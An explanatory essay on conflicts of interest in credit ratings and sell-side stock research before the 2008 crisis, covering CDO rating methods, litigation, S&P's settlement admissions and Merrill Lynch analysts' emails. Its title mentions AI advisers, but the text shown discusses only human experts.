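# Conflicts of interest in credit ratings and stock analysts' recommendations, and what they imply for AI advisers

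## Who pays for credit ratings and stock research, and what do the experts decide?

A credit rating agency, such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's (S&P), grades a bond by how likely investors are to get their money back. A stock analyst at a bank or broker tells investors whether to buy a company's shares. In the United States before 2008, much of the money for this work came from the companies and banks whose securities the experts judged, and little came directly from the investors who relied on their judgments. This was a conflict of interest, because the experts owed investors honest advice but depended on the companies and banks for income.

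Economists have studied rating agencies and stock analysts closely, partly because both left long records of dated opinions that anyone can compare with what happened later. The main question has been whether these opinions are biased, meaning that they lean systematically in one direction across many judgments, whether or not anyone intends it. Bias can be present even when each judgment is defensible, meaning that a competent, honest expert could have reached it on the same facts. The same question now arises for AI advisers, since the company that builds one may earn more from some answers than from others.

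### What a rating means

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. Its issuer (a company, a government, or a legal entity that a bank sets up for the purpose) promises interest and repayment, and a rating is an agency's opinion on whether the issuer will keep that promise. The two largest agencies mean slightly different things by a rating. S&P estimates the probability of default, roughly the chance that the issuer fails to pay. Moody's estimates expected loss, which is that chance multiplied by the share of their money investors would then lose. If one bond has a 2% chance of a default that would cost holders half their money, and another has a 1% chance of a default that would cost them everything, the expected loss on each is 1%. Moody's measure therefore rates them equally, while S&P's treats the first as twice as risky.

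The agencies express these estimates as letter grades. S&P's scale runs from AAA through AA, A and BBB down to D for default, with pluses and minuses in between. Moody's uses Aaa, Aa1, Aa2 and so on. Ratings of BBB- or higher are called investment grade, and lower ratings are called junk. According to S&P figures quoted in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 0.04% of mortgage securities first rated AAA had defaulted by September 2007, compared with 1.09% of those first rated BBB.

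American regulators made high ratings more valuable to bond sellers. The economist Lawrence White (2010), in *Markets*, traces this to 1936, when bank regulators barred banks from holding bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. State insurance regulators later tied the capital that insurers must hold to the ratings of their bonds. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, did much the same for securities firms. It worried that a bogus agency might sell AAA ratings, so it accepted only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" and immediately put Moody's, S&P and Fitch in that category. It admitted a few more agencies over the next 25 years, but mergers absorbed them. White cites the usual estimates of market share, which are 40% each for Moody's and S&P and 15% for Fitch.

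A bank could now satisfy its supervisors by following the ratings, whatever its own staff thought of the bond. The rules also gave sellers a reason to design securities that would earn high ratings. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, give the example of an investor who may hold only investment-grade debt. That investor cannot buy risky B-rated company loans, but can buy a AAA security backed by a pool of those loans, which will usually yield more than an ordinary AAA company bond. They doubt that regulation is the full explanation, though. Most of the rules would have accepted AA just as readily, and AA bonds defaulted hardly more often than AAA ones, yet sellers produced far more AAA. They suggest that many investors sorted bonds by rule of thumb and treated only AAA as riskless.

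### How issuers came to pay

John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, for railroad bonds, and sold them to investors in manuals. This arrangement, in which the users of ratings pay for them, usually by subscription, is called investor-pays. Investors seem to have valued the ratings well before regulators gave them legal force, even though public information explained most of the grades. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023), in *The Value of Ratings*, found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, its yield rose, meaning that buyers demanded a higher return for holding it.

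Around 1970 the large agencies switched to issuer-pays, in which the seller of a security pays for its rating (economists later used the switch to test whether payment raises ratings). Nobody has settled why they switched, but White lists four possible reasons. Fast photocopiers were spreading, and the agencies may have feared that investors would copy a friend's manual instead of buying one. The Penn Central railroad's bankruptcy in 1970 frightened the bond market, which may have made issuers willing to pay for someone to vouch for them, though White objects that it should have made investors more willing to pay too. The agencies may also have realized belatedly that regulation had made their approval necessary to issuers. Or the switch may have been partly accidental. Ratings can be funded by different groups, just as newspapers can be funded by readers, advertisers or both, and such markets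 sometimes shift from one model to another for idiosyncratic reasons.

Investor-pays does have the weakness described in the photocopier story, because ratings are easy to pass on and people who can get them free will not subscribe. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) shows in a formal model that investor-pays is efficient if the agency can stop this free riding, and otherwise produces too few ratings. Issuer-pays avoids the problem because the agency is paid before anyone reads the rating. Vickie Tillman (2006), an S&P executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that S&P posts its ratings free on its website. She added that S&P is not an auditor and relies on issuers for accurate information, so the party that pays also supplies most of the facts. When White (2009) testified to the same committee, three smaller American agencies were still selling to investors,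 but issuer-pays agencies accounted for 99% of outstanding ratings.

The new arrangement gave agencies a motive to inflate ratings to keep customers, but they seem to have done little of this for about three decades. White attributes this mainly to the agencies' concern for their reputations. It also helped that there were thousands of issuers, so no single one could threaten an agency by leaving, and that the debts were simple enough for outsiders to spot an absurd rating. Most complaints in those years were that ratings were too low. In 1995 a Colorado school district sued Moody's, alleging that it had rated the district's bonds too low as punishment for not ordering a rating. The court dismissed the case.

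### Pools, tranches and the AAA share

The ratings at the centre of the 2008 crisis were for a newer and less transparent kind of bond, the residential mortgage-backed security (RMBS). To make one, a bank pools a large number of home loans and sells bonds that are repaid from the borrowers' monthly payments. It sells several classes of bond, called tranches, on the same pool, ranked by the order in which they bear losses.

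Suppose the loans total $100 million. The bank creates a $75 million tranche at the top with a AAA rating, a $20 million tranche beneath it, and a $5 million "equity" tranche at the bottom, which is unrated and takes the first losses.

| Loss on the pool | Equity tranche ($5m) loses | Middle tranche ($20m) loses | AAA tranche ($75m) loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4m | $4m | 0 | 0 |
| $10m | $5m | $5m | 0 |
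| $25m | $5m | $20m | 0 |
| $30m | $5m | $20m | $5m |

The AAA tranche loses nothing until the pool has lost more than $25 million. If lenders recover half of what a defaulting borrower owes, half of the pool, by value, would have to default before losses reached that amount. A bank can therefore create a AAA bond from loans that nobody would consider safe individually.

The agency therefore decides, in effect, how large the AAA tranche may be. The arranger, typically an investment bank, sends the agency a proposed structure and a spreadsheet describing each loan. An analyst uses a statistical model of past mortgage defaults to estimate how much cushion the AAA tranche needs, then compares that with the cushion in the proposed structure. Analysts and bankers often negotiated over the details at this stage. The analyst then takes a recommendation to a committee of colleagues, who vote on it.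 The arranger can appeal the decision.

Bankers also repackaged the resulting tranches in the same way. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a tranched security whose pool holds bonds, loans or tranches of other deals. Suppose the middle tranche above includes a $3 million BBB slice, which absorbs the pool's losses between $5 million and $8 million. A banker buys 100 such slices from 100 similar pools, puts them into a $300 million CDO, and again sells the top 75%, or $225 million, as AAA. If 20 of the pools lose $8 million each and the others lose less than $5 million each, the CDO loses $60 million and its AAA holders lose nothing. If all 100 pools lose $8 million each, every slice is worthless and the CDO's AAA holders lose everything. The AAA tranche of each original pool would still have a $17 million cushion against further losses.

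The safety of a CDO depends heavily on correlation, meaning how much mortgage pools tend to go bad together. The agencies could use records of past defaults to rate mortgage pools, but their CDO models relied more on assumptions, including one about correlation. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, neither Moody's nor S&P re-examined the mortgage securities inside a CDO, and their models used the securities' existing ratings instead.

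Researchers who study CDOs compare the share of a CDO that an agency rates AAA with the model-implied AAA share, which is the largest share the agency's own credit model would allow. The adjustment is the share granted minus the model-implied share. If the model allows 70% and the committee grants 75%, the adjustment is 5 percentage points. At invented but plausible interest rates of 5% on the AAA tranche and 7% on the one below, moving $5 million from the lower tranche to the upper saves the issuer $100,000 a year.

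### The size of the business before 2008

Benmelech and Dlugosz estimate that 70% to 85% of the securities in a typical deal were rated AAA. Worldwide sales of CDOs rose from $157.4 billion in 2004 to $551.7 billion in 2006. In his opening statement in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' hearing record, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), Senator Carl Levin cited an S&P figure of nearly $2 trillion for all mortgage securities underwritten between 2000 and 2006.

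At the height of the market, S&P generally charged between $40,000 and $135,000 to rate the tranches of an RMBS, and between $30,000 and $750,000 to rate those of a CDO. It charged extra for surveillance, the later monitoring of a rating. These fees were small relative to the deals, but S&P rated about 700 RMBS in 2002 and more than 1,600 in 2006. Its revenue from RMBS and mortgage-related CDOs rose from $64 million to $265 million over the same years. Structured finance, the industry's term for pooled and tranched products like these, made up 36% of S&P's ratings revenue in 2002 and 49% in 2007. The combined revenue of the three big agencies rose from nearly $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007.

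### How banks paid for stock research

Sell-side analysts, who work at a bank or broker and publish research for its investing clients, write most stock recommendations. Nobody pays a fee for a recommendation the way an issuer pays for a rating. An analyst usually follows the companies in one industry, talks to their managers, customers and suppliers, forecasts their earnings, and makes a recommendation, which in its simplest form is buy, hold or sell. Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), describe how recommendations reached clients in the 1990s. Analysts spoke on a conference call about two hours before the market opened, salespeople then phoned the larger clients, and small customers might wait for a report in the post. On the day of a new "buy" recommendation, the share price typically rose 3% and trading in the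 share doubled.

The bank earned money from this research indirectly. Clients paid commissions when they traded through the bank, and good research was supposed to attract trades. But large investors regularly used one firm's ideas and traded through another, wherever the price was best, so it was hard to tell how much any analyst had earned for the bank.

The corporate finance division had no such trouble, because it collected a fee on each deal. A company making an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, hires a bank as underwriter to prepare and sell the shares. The underwriter is expected to have an analyst follow the shares afterwards. In surveys that Michaely and Womack cite, about 75% of the chief executives and finance chiefs who took companies public in the 1990s named the quality of the research department and its analyst's reputation as key factors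 in choosing a lead underwriter. Underwriting fees therefore helped fund the research that attracted these companies.

An affiliated analyst works for a firm that underwrites the securities of the company the analyst covers, or has other banking business with it. Unaffiliated analysts often cover the same company at the same time, so researchers could compare the two groups. Timing also made the comparison easier, because SEC rules barred the underwriter's analysts from publishing opinions for 25 days after an IPO, and analysts elsewhere typically waited too.

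### The two arrangements compared

| | Credit ratings under issuer-pays | Sell-side stock research |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The issuer, deal by deal | Investing clients through commissions; companies through underwriting and merger fees |
| Who relies on the judgment | Bond investors and their regulators | Investing clients, and anyone who follows the news |
| Who chooses the expert | The issuer, or the bank that arranges the deal | The company, when it picks an underwriter; other brokers decide for themselves whether to cover it |
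| When the outcome is known | Over the years until the bond defaults or pays off | Prices move daily, but a fair verdict takes months or years |

The choice of expert matters as much as the payment. In rating shopping, an issuer asks several agencies for ratings and publishes only the most favourable, which can bias the published ratings upward even if no agency changes its judgment. In rating catering, an agency loosens its judgment to win or keep the business. Stock research has no exact counterpart to shopping, because a company can choose who gets its banking business but cannot stop an unaffiliated analyst from publishing a "sell" recommendation.

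Credit ratings and stock recommendations take time to prove right or wrong, and a single case shows little. A publication from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, contrasts ratings with sweaters, which buyers can try on before paying. One default does not show that a BBB rating was wrong, because a few BBB bonds are expected to default. Judging the grade requires comparing the number of defaults in a large sample of BBB bonds with the number expected. Share prices give quicker feedback, but they also move with the whole market. Researchers therefore use excess return, which is a share's return minus that of a comparison group, such as companies of similar size. A recommended share that gains 12% while its peers gain 15% has an excess return of minus 3 percentage points, though the client who bought it has made money and may not complain.

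## Why was it so hard to fault any single rating or recommendation?

A credit rating or stock recommendation depends on a series of choices, and competent experts can disagree about most of them. A critic who thinks the result is too generous has to show that some choice was unreasonable or that the expert did not believe the result, and either is hard to show for a single case.

### How an agency rated a CDO

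Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, use the agencies' manuals and conversations with people in the industry to describe how the agencies rate CDOs. As with a mortgage security, the underwriter first proposes a structure. But a CDO's pool is often incomplete then, so the analyst has to work from the assets the underwriter expects to buy.

The analyst assumes a probability of default for each asset, a recovery rate (the share of the money owed that investors get back after a default), and a correlation between defaults. A computer then simulates the pool's future thousands of times. In the standard method, the Gaussian copula, the program gives every borrower a random score in each run, and a borrower whose score falls below a set level defaults. Part of the score reflects conditions common to all borrowers, such as the state of the economy, and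 the rest is specific to that borrower. A higher correlation puts more weight on the common part, so more borrowers default together in bad runs. The runs produce a loss distribution, which shows how often each size of loss occurred.

The agency compares this distribution with its default standard, the highest probability of default it accepts for a given grade. Fitch's standard for a seven-year AAA tranche was 0.08%, or eight runs in 10,000, so the analyst looks for the loss that only eight runs exceed. This is the AAA scenario default rate (a loss rate, despite the name). If this rate is 30%, the model-implied AAA share is 70%.

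A separate calculation tests whether the tranche's holders would still get their interest and principal on time. The underwriter normally runs it, using free software from the agencies. The test might cover four patterns in the timing of defaults, four interest rate paths and four recovery rates, which makes 64 combinations. For each combination, the underwriter finds the highest default rate the pool can have without harming the tranche. The lowest of the 64 results is the break-even default rate. In Griffin and Tang's example it is 30.72%, just above the scenario default rate of 30%, so the tranche qualifies for AAA.

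The agencies also had to choose the tests. In June 2006 S&P switched from the lowest break-even rate to the 5th percentile for AAA tranches, which with 64 combinations means disregarding roughly the three worst. A tranche that failed the old test could now pass with no change in its assets. It is hard to say which rule was correct. The old one was somewhat arbitrary too, since the worst of 200 combinations would probably be worse than the worst of 64.

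The correlation assumption could decide the grade by itself. An approximation by the finance theorist Oldrich Vasicek shows this. It replaces the simulation with a formula for a large pool of identical loans:

scenario default rate = (1 − R) × Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(1 − D)) ÷ √(1 − ρ)]

Here p is each loan's probability of default, R the recovery rate, ρ the correlation, D the default standard, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Take invented loans with a 10% chance of default over seven years and a 40% recovery rate, and apply Fitch's 0.08% standard:

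| Correlation | Scenario default rate | Model-implied AAA share | Does a tranche with a 30.72% break-even rate pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 23.0% | 77.0% | Yes |
| 0.15 | 28.5% | 71.5% | Yes |
| 0.20 | 33.5% | 66.5% | No |

An analyst who assumed a correlation of 0.15 and a colleague who assumed 0.20 would disagree about the same tranche. They could not easily settle the argument by looking at past defaults, because waves of defaults large enough to measure correlation well had been rare. Griffin and Tang describe a real pool of 210 assets from 91 borrowers, in which the average correlation was 0.22.

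The rating committee could then depart from the model. The agencies said openly that their committees considered things the model left out, such as the pool manager's experience, the legal documents, insurance on the senior tranches, and standby credit. Griffin and Tang found that the AAA share was usually larger than the model implied, but for any one CDO the committee could point to a feature of the deal that seemed to justify the difference.

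### How an analyst arrived at "buy"

Stock analysts had no equivalent of the 0.08% standard. They commonly valued a company by comparing it with others they judged similar. Suppose a network-equipment company earns $2 a share and its shares cost $40. Comparing it with established equipment makers that trade at 15 times earnings gives a value of $30 a share, so the analyst should advise selling. Comparing it with fast-growing internet suppliers that trade at 25 times earnings gives $50, so the shares look cheap. The company may well resemble both groups.

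Whether "buy" is good advice also depends on the investor's time horizon. If the analyst expects one bad year followed by several good ones, "buy" is sensible advice for someone saving for retirement but poor advice for a fund that must report its results every quarter.

Banks also defined their own rating labels. One bank might say "buy" when it expected a share to rise 15% within a year, and another when it expected a share to beat its industry, even if the whole industry fell. The labels at Robertson Stephens, which published research on technology companies, included "strong buy", "buy" and "long term attractive". In April 2001 it downgraded Sycamore Networks, an optical equipment maker, from "buy" to "long term attractive". The shares closed that day at $7.25, after trading at around $150 the previous summer. Investors who later sued the bank said the public often received the label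 without the analysis behind it.

Finally, analysts decided when to speak. An analyst with doubts about a company could wait for its next results before changing the recommendation, or quietly stop covering it. Waiting could be prudent, since one bad quarter may mean little, but it also gave clients no new statement to dispute.

### What one bad outcome shows

A AAA tranche that only just meets Fitch's seven-year standard has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of defaulting. If an agency correctly rates 1,000 such tranches and their defaults are independent, the chance that at least one defaults is still 55%.

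A single default is some evidence of a mistake, though. If the tranche's true risk was 2%, a default was 25 times as likely as it would have been at 0.08%, so anyone who already thought an error of that size plausible should suspect it more strongly after a default. But the default does not show whether the analyst believed the estimate, and most tranches with inflated ratings never default. A tranche with a 2% risk survives 98 times out of 100, and its holders then have no reason to find out that its rating was too high.

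Many defaults are stronger evidence of faulty ratings than one, but not in proportion to their number, because one housing slump can ruin hundreds of CDOs. S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told a House committee in October 2008 that "virtually no one" had anticipated what was occurring. Griffin and Tang doubt that bad luck alone explains the defaults. They cite Longstaff and Rajan, who inferred from the prices of a credit index between 2003 and 2005 that investors expected losses of 35% about once in 763 years. Blaming bad luck alone might mean believing that such an event had just happened. But the index tracked company debt, so it is only a rough guide to mortgages.

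Share prices are an even noisier test. If an excellent analyst's "buy" recommendations beat comparable shares 55% of the time, the other 45% do not. Robertson Stephens repeated its "buy" on Sycamore in November 2000, February 2001 and March 2001, when the shares closed at about $68, $26 and $12. An analyst who sincerely thought the shares were worth $100 had more reason to recommend them at $12 than at $68, unless the fall itself was a reason to reconsider.

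### Opinions in court

An investor who can prove that an expert lied may sue for fraud, but American courts make this harder when the statement was an opinion. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a case about directors who had recommended a merger to shareholders, the Supreme Court held that people can be liable for stating opinions they do not hold, but only if the statement also misleads people about its subject. Lower courts therefore looked for opinions that were both "objectively and subjectively false".

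*Podany v. Robertson Stephens* shows what this meant for stock analysts. According to the investors' complaints, Paul Johnson, the bank's telecommunications analyst, had put $50,000 into Siara Systems, a private start-up, without the approval the bank's rules required. Ten months later Redback Networks, which Johnson covered, agreed to buy Siara for shares then worth $4.3 billion, although Siara had no products, customers or revenue. The bank's reports praised the deal and recommended Redback. When the purchase closed in March 2000, Johnson received Redback shares worth about $9.9 million. In the similar complaint about Sycamore, a $75,000 stake in another start-up had turned into $2.3 million of Sycamore shares.

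In 2004 the federal judge Lynch dismissed both complaints in *Opinion and Order*, even while taking these facts as true, as judges must when a defendant asks them to dismiss a suit. The investors argued that no reasonable analyst could have liked such mergers. Lynch answered that courts should not second-guess forecasts, and that views which later looked reckless had often been the conventional wisdom on Wall Street. The investors also argued that Johnson had a motive to lie. Lynch replied that the bank's reports had warned that employees might own shares in the companies discussed, and that owning shares can be a sign of believing in a company. The investors then pointed to similar allegations about the bank's advice on a third company, Corvis. Lynch held that fraud in one recommendation does not establish fraud in another, since otherwise one successful claim would "declare open season"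 on everything the bank had published. Lynch also found that the three arguments together were not enough.

The investors in the Corvis suit had fared better before the same judge. They alleged that Johnson was telling colleagues that Corvis was overvalued while advising the public to buy it, and that Johnson and the bank sold their own Corvis shares at the earliest opportunity. These were specific words and acts that contradicted the published advice. An analyst who kept any doubts private, or had none, ran much less risk, however much the advice helped the bank. The rule reasonably prevents investors from suing over every forecast that goes wrong. But it also means that a court looks at recommendations one at a time, and a bias across hundreds of them may not be visible in any one.

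Rating agencies could also invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which generally shields opinions on matters of public concern unless the speaker knew that they were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. According to Crowell & Moring's *Ratings Agencies May be Held Liable for Fraud for Misleading Ratings*, a law firm's account of *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley*, the judge accepted in 2009 that this protection usually covers ratings. The case concerned Cheyne, a vehicle that borrowed money to buy mortgage securities and other long-term assets. S&P and Moody's had rated its senior notes AAA. The D&O Diary's *Rating Agencies First Amendment Defense Rejected in Subprime Suit* (2009) reports that the judge refused to apply the protection to these ratings because the agencies had given them only to "a select group of investors" rather than to the public.

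Three years later the same judge had to decide whether the fraud claim should go to trial. Some New York state courts had treated ratings as facts, while federal courts had treated them as opinions. Scheindlin (2012), in *Opinion and Order*, called them "fact-based opinions", because issuing a rating implies that the agency has analysed data and reached a reasoned conclusion. The investors still had to show that the ratings were misleading and that the agencies had not believed them, and Cheyne's later collapse could not prove either point.

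The investors relied on an expert, who testified that the facts did not justify the ratings, and on the agencies' own emails. Moody's lead analyst had written that there was "no actual data backing the current model assumptions". S&P's lead analyst had found it difficult to explain the agency's numbers "since there is no science behind it". Committee members testified that they had honestly believed the ratings, and the agencies' lawyers dismissed the emails as gossip. The emails are not conclusive, since an analyst can think a model is poor and still think a bond is safe. Scheindlin ruled that a jury could reasonably side with the investors. The parties settled in April 2013, two weeks before trial, according to Robbins Geller, the investors' law firm.

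The US Justice Department took a broader approach when it sued S&P in February 2013. According to Quinn Emanuel's *November 2013 Securities Litigation Update* (2013), the government made two claims. The first was that in 2007 S&P had issued ratings on more than 700 CDOs that did not reflect its true opinion. The second was that S&P had deceived investors by advertising its ratings as independent and objective while altering its models to keep market share. To prove the second claim, the government did not have to show that any particular rating was wrong.

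S&P responded that its statements about independence were "puffery", meaning vague boasts that no sensible investor takes literally. Judge David Carter refused to dismiss the case in July 2013. According to Legal Newsline's *Federal judge gives DOJ's lawsuit against S&P the green light*, he thought the "shalls" and "must nots" in S&P's policies were specific claims about how it worked. S&P also argued that the banks had the same models and information and so could not have been fooled. *S&P Loses the First Round Against the DOJ* (Posner, 2013) quotes Carter's reply, which asked whether S&P was saying that its ratings added "absolutely zero material value". S&P settled with the U.S. Department of Justice in 2015, so no trial tested the government's evidence.

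Other judges were more sympathetic to S&P. *Supreme Court Denies Plaintiffs' Petition for Certiorari in Securities Case Against McGraw-Hill* (2015), by Cahill, a law firm that represented S&P's parent company, describes a suit that a New York court dismissed in 2012 because the statements at issue were legally immaterial. An appeals court agreed. In June 2013 another New York judge dismissed a fraud claim over S&P's rating of Fannie Mae shares. According to Cahill, the judge held that investors can sue over a rating only if the agency did not believe it.

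In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court made it slightly easier for investors to sue over opinions. A pharmacy company had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out wrong, but that it can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear, such as that the company never consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a AAA rating that an analyst sincerely believed might mislead investors if the agency had never looked at the relevant data. The ruling dealt with documents that companies file when they sell securities, and investors still have to identify the specific facts that were left out.

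The agencies also used the lack of proof about individual ratings to defend themselves outside court. In October 2008, Sharma testified that there was "no evidence of any misconduct by our analysts", and that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang write that the statement "seems correct", since an SEC examination of more than two million emails had turned up only a few embarrassing ones. But emails are much more likely to expose a person who knowingly bends a standard than to reveal hundreds of small, reasonable choices that mostly favoured the issuer.

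## How did business interests reach the people making the judgments?

Rating agencies and banks had rules meant to keep business interests from influencing their experts' judgments. Under the code S&P published in 2004, an issuer's fee "must not be a factor" in a rating, and a 2005 policy forbade employees to sway an analyst by mentioning a client's business with the company. Merrill Lynch, one of the world's largest brokers, forbade its stock analysts to show unpublished ratings to its bankers, with a few exceptions. Rules like these can stop a manager from asking for a particular rating, but they do less to stop one from choosing a lenient model, delaying a round of downgrades, or promoting the analysts who bring in business.

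The firmest evidence comes from S&P's own admissions. In 2015 it paid $1.375 billion to settle suits by the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia, and it agreed to the account of its conduct in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*. That account describes what S&P's managers did and wrote, but S&P did not concede fraud or that any particular rating was wrong. Federal officials described the admissions more strongly than the account supports. In the department's press release, *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P*, one official said S&P had admitted "allowing the pursuit of profits to bias its ratings".

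### Updating the CDO model

In 2004, S&P was updating CDO Evaluator, the program it used to rate CDOs, to what became version 3.0, or E3. The head of its global CDO group, who directed part of the work, set two goals for the update. One was to have little effect on CDOs that owned junk-rated assets, to protect that business. The other was to raise the ratings of investment-grade deals by two or three notches (one notch is a step such as A to A+), to win S&P a larger share of synthetic CDOs. These take on the risk of bonds through contracts instead of owning them.

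Both goals specified the result before anyone had finished estimating the risk. When a senior analyst proposed changes that would have reduced S&P's market share, the head of the group objected, and by his account so did the manager in charge of CDOs that owned their assets. In May 2004 the group head told colleagues to start testing his own table of default assumptions with customers. He later said this decision was "in part based upon business decisions, considerations". S&P never adopted the table, so the episode is better evidence of what managers wanted than of what ended up in the model.

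S&P planned to release E3 some time after July 11, 2005, and sent information about it to several investment banks. On July 18 and 19 an S&P client manager passed on one bank's view that the old version had given the "best" results of the three agencies for CDOs with certain low-rated assets, an advantage S&P would lose under E3. The bank also said E3 would not win S&P business in higher-quality deals, because Moody's and Fitch were already more generous there. On July 20 the new head of the CDO group told the executive in charge of structured finance that the release had been "toned down and slowed down" until S&P could find a way to deal with the problem.

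Consulting the banks was reasonable, since people who use a model often find its mistakes. But the bank's complaint, as S&P's staff summarized it, was about which agency would give the better result. No one reported the bank arguing that E3 overstated the risk.

S&P employees described something similar in internal emails about the company's model for mortgage securities. According to the exhibits in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, one employee complained in March 2005 that a new version could have been released months earlier if staff had not had to "massage" the figures for subprime and Alt-A loans to protect S&P's market share. Subprime loans go to borrowers with weak credit records, and Alt-A loans fall between subprime and prime. Another employee objected in June 2005 that changing criteria to "get the deal" put the whole S&P franchise at risk.

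Pressure on a model can affect far more ratings than pressure on an analyst. The delay of S&P's new version could affect every deal rated with the old one in the meantime, even if the analyst running the program did not know why the new version was late.

### Putting off the downgrades

S&P had a separate surveillance group that monitored ratings after they were issued. On November 14, 2006, the head of surveillance for mortgage securities sent executives a spreadsheet titled "Subprime_Trouble.XLS". In more than half of the subprime deals S&P had rated that year, severely delinquent loans already equalled at least a quarter of the cushion protecting the lowest-rated tranche.

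On February 7, 2007, her staff proposed a public warning, called CreditWatch Negative, on the lower tranches of about 30 deals and wanted to put tranches from about 20 more on an internal list. The agenda also provided for further rating actions, but only after the "impact of rating actions to the SF [structured finance] business" had been "discussed and understood". Five days later, a committee that included members of the group rating new mortgage deals approved warnings on 18 tranches from 11 deals.

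The delay mattered for CDOs because S&P's CDO model took the existing ratings of mortgage securities as given. If S&P had cut a BBB tranche to BB, the model would have assigned that tranche a higher chance of default in every CDO that held it, which would have tended to shrink the share of the CDO that qualified for AAA under the model. From February 7 until July 10, S&P kept issuing and confirming ratings for CDOs backed largely by subprime mortgage securities, without adjusting its CDO criteria for the downgrades its analysts anticipated in their reports.

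By June the figures were much worse. Analysts had re-run all 18,000 subprime ratings issued since 1996, and for tranches rated BBB or lower, severely delinquent loans on average exceeded the whole cushion. On June 27 the surveillance head forwarded a colleague's estimate that losses on the 2006 loans could pass 25%, and commented that, if it was right, S&P "could see defaults at 'AA' and 'AAA.'" Two days later S&P decided to speed up its review. On July 10 it put 612 classes of subprime securities on CreditWatch, and on July 12 it announced large-scale downgrades.

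S&P admitted this sequence of events, but the motive is less clear. Several colleagues said the surveillance head regularly complained that executives would not let her downgrade because they feared losing business. But right after the February decision, she wrote that she was "fine with where we are". A manager said he was told at the time that the executive in charge of structured finance, who was outside the analytical staff, had decided on only "incremental downgrades". His account is second-hand, though it came from inside the company.

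In February, an honest committee could have wanted a few more months of data, because some delinquent borrowers catch up. That reason was weaker by June, although S&P acted within a month of the June 11 report. Waiting for mortgage data also doesn't seem to require rating new CDOs as if nothing were expected to change.

### Watching market share

Moody's also made admissions in a 2017 settlement, but the evidence about its day-to-day management comes mainly from the Senate subcommittee's documents. According to a December 2003 email, a Moody's team had a 96% market share against a target of 95%. A list of one team's top achievements for 2005 began with protecting its share of one part of the CDO market. In October 2007, as the market for these securities was collapsing, an employee asked whether a drop from more than 98% of deals to 94% was concerning.

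Most companies track market share, and doing so does not prove that anyone changed a rating. But managers see market share figures every quarter, while the accuracy of a rating may take years to become clear. Staff who want to do well will tend to pay attention to the figures their managers ask about.

Some emails connect a client's reaction to a rating decision. In April 2006 a Moody's employee was comfortable keeping the levels a committee had set, since a large adjustment "would be hard to explain to Bear", apparently the investment bank Bear Stearns. In October 2006 another warned colleagues that concessions made to get deals rated "will be used against us". The worry was that a banker who won an exception on one deal, even a defensible one, would ask for it again, and it could become the starting point for the next deal.

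The SEC (2008) examined Fitch, Moody's and S&P over ten months, covering their work since January 2004. About 50 of its staff reviewed more than 100,000 pages of internal records, according to CFO magazine. None of the agencies had specific and comprehensive written procedures for rating RMBS and CDOs. They did not always document why they departed from their models or who took part in important steps. They also appeared to monitor old ratings less rigorously than they assigned new ones. The D&O Diary's *SEC Finds Credit Rating Conflicts and Shortcomings* (2008) quotes the staff's report on fee discussions and market share.

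The SEC concluded that the agencies had not always managed their conflicts of interest appropriately, but it did not find that a fee had bought a rating. It announced no enforcement action at the time. The missing records would have made it difficult to establish that a fee had influenced a rating. If a committee grants a larger AAA share than the model allows and writes down no reason, an examiner cannot tell whether it did so because the pool had a good manager or because the client was important.

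### Pay and banking work

Stock analysts often shared in the fees their firms earned, while rating analysts were kept one step away from fees, at least on paper. According to Michaely and Womack, a stock analyst's pay depended mainly on reputation, measured largely by an annual magazine poll of more than 750 money managers, and on the revenue the analyst brought in, for instance by helping to win underwriting deals. They report that analysts who helped win deals could earn bonuses two to four times those of analysts who did not. That figure comes from press articles, not their own measurements, so it is only a rough guide.

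Analysts could also learn what was expected of them from a general instruction. In 1992 the *Wall Street Journal* published a Morgan Stanley memo that described a policy of making no "negative or controversial comments about our clients". The research department was also meant to understand this policy.

The most detailed case is Merrill Lynch's. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, began investigating its internet research in June 2001. On April 8, 2002, his office went to court with an affidavit by Eric Dinallo, the head of its investor protection bureau, according to the Alabama Securities Commission's (2002) own order on Merrill. Merrill rated stocks on a five-point scale: buy, accumulate, neutral, reduce and sell. The affidavit alleged that the analysts never used the bottom two, which left a "de facto three point rating system", according to passages quoted in *Rise and Fall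 of a Rock Star*, an account by the law firm Moss & Gilmore. The affidavit also described the analysts as "quasi-investment bankers" who used their coverage to attract and keep banking clients.

The affidavit became famous for its emails. One described the internet company Excite@Home as "such a piece of crap", according to InternetNews' *New York AG Hits Merrill on 'Tainted' Advice*. A later SEC complaint against Henry Blodget, who led Merrill's internet research, includes dates, so his private remarks can be compared with the published ratings. Each rating had one part for the next 12 months and another for the longer term.

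| Company | What Blodget wrote privately | Published rating |
|---|---|---|
| InfoSpace | "piece of junk" (October 20, 2000) | Buy / buy |
| LifeMinders | "Shame on me/us for giving them any benefit of doubt" (December 4, 2000) | Accumulate / buy, repeated December 21 |
| GoTo.com | "nothin", when a client asked what was interesting about it except banking fees (January 11, 2001) | Neutral / buy, published that day |
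| Excite@Home | "as a standalone business, it's falling apart" (January 29, 2001) | Accumulate / accumulate, repeated March 8 |

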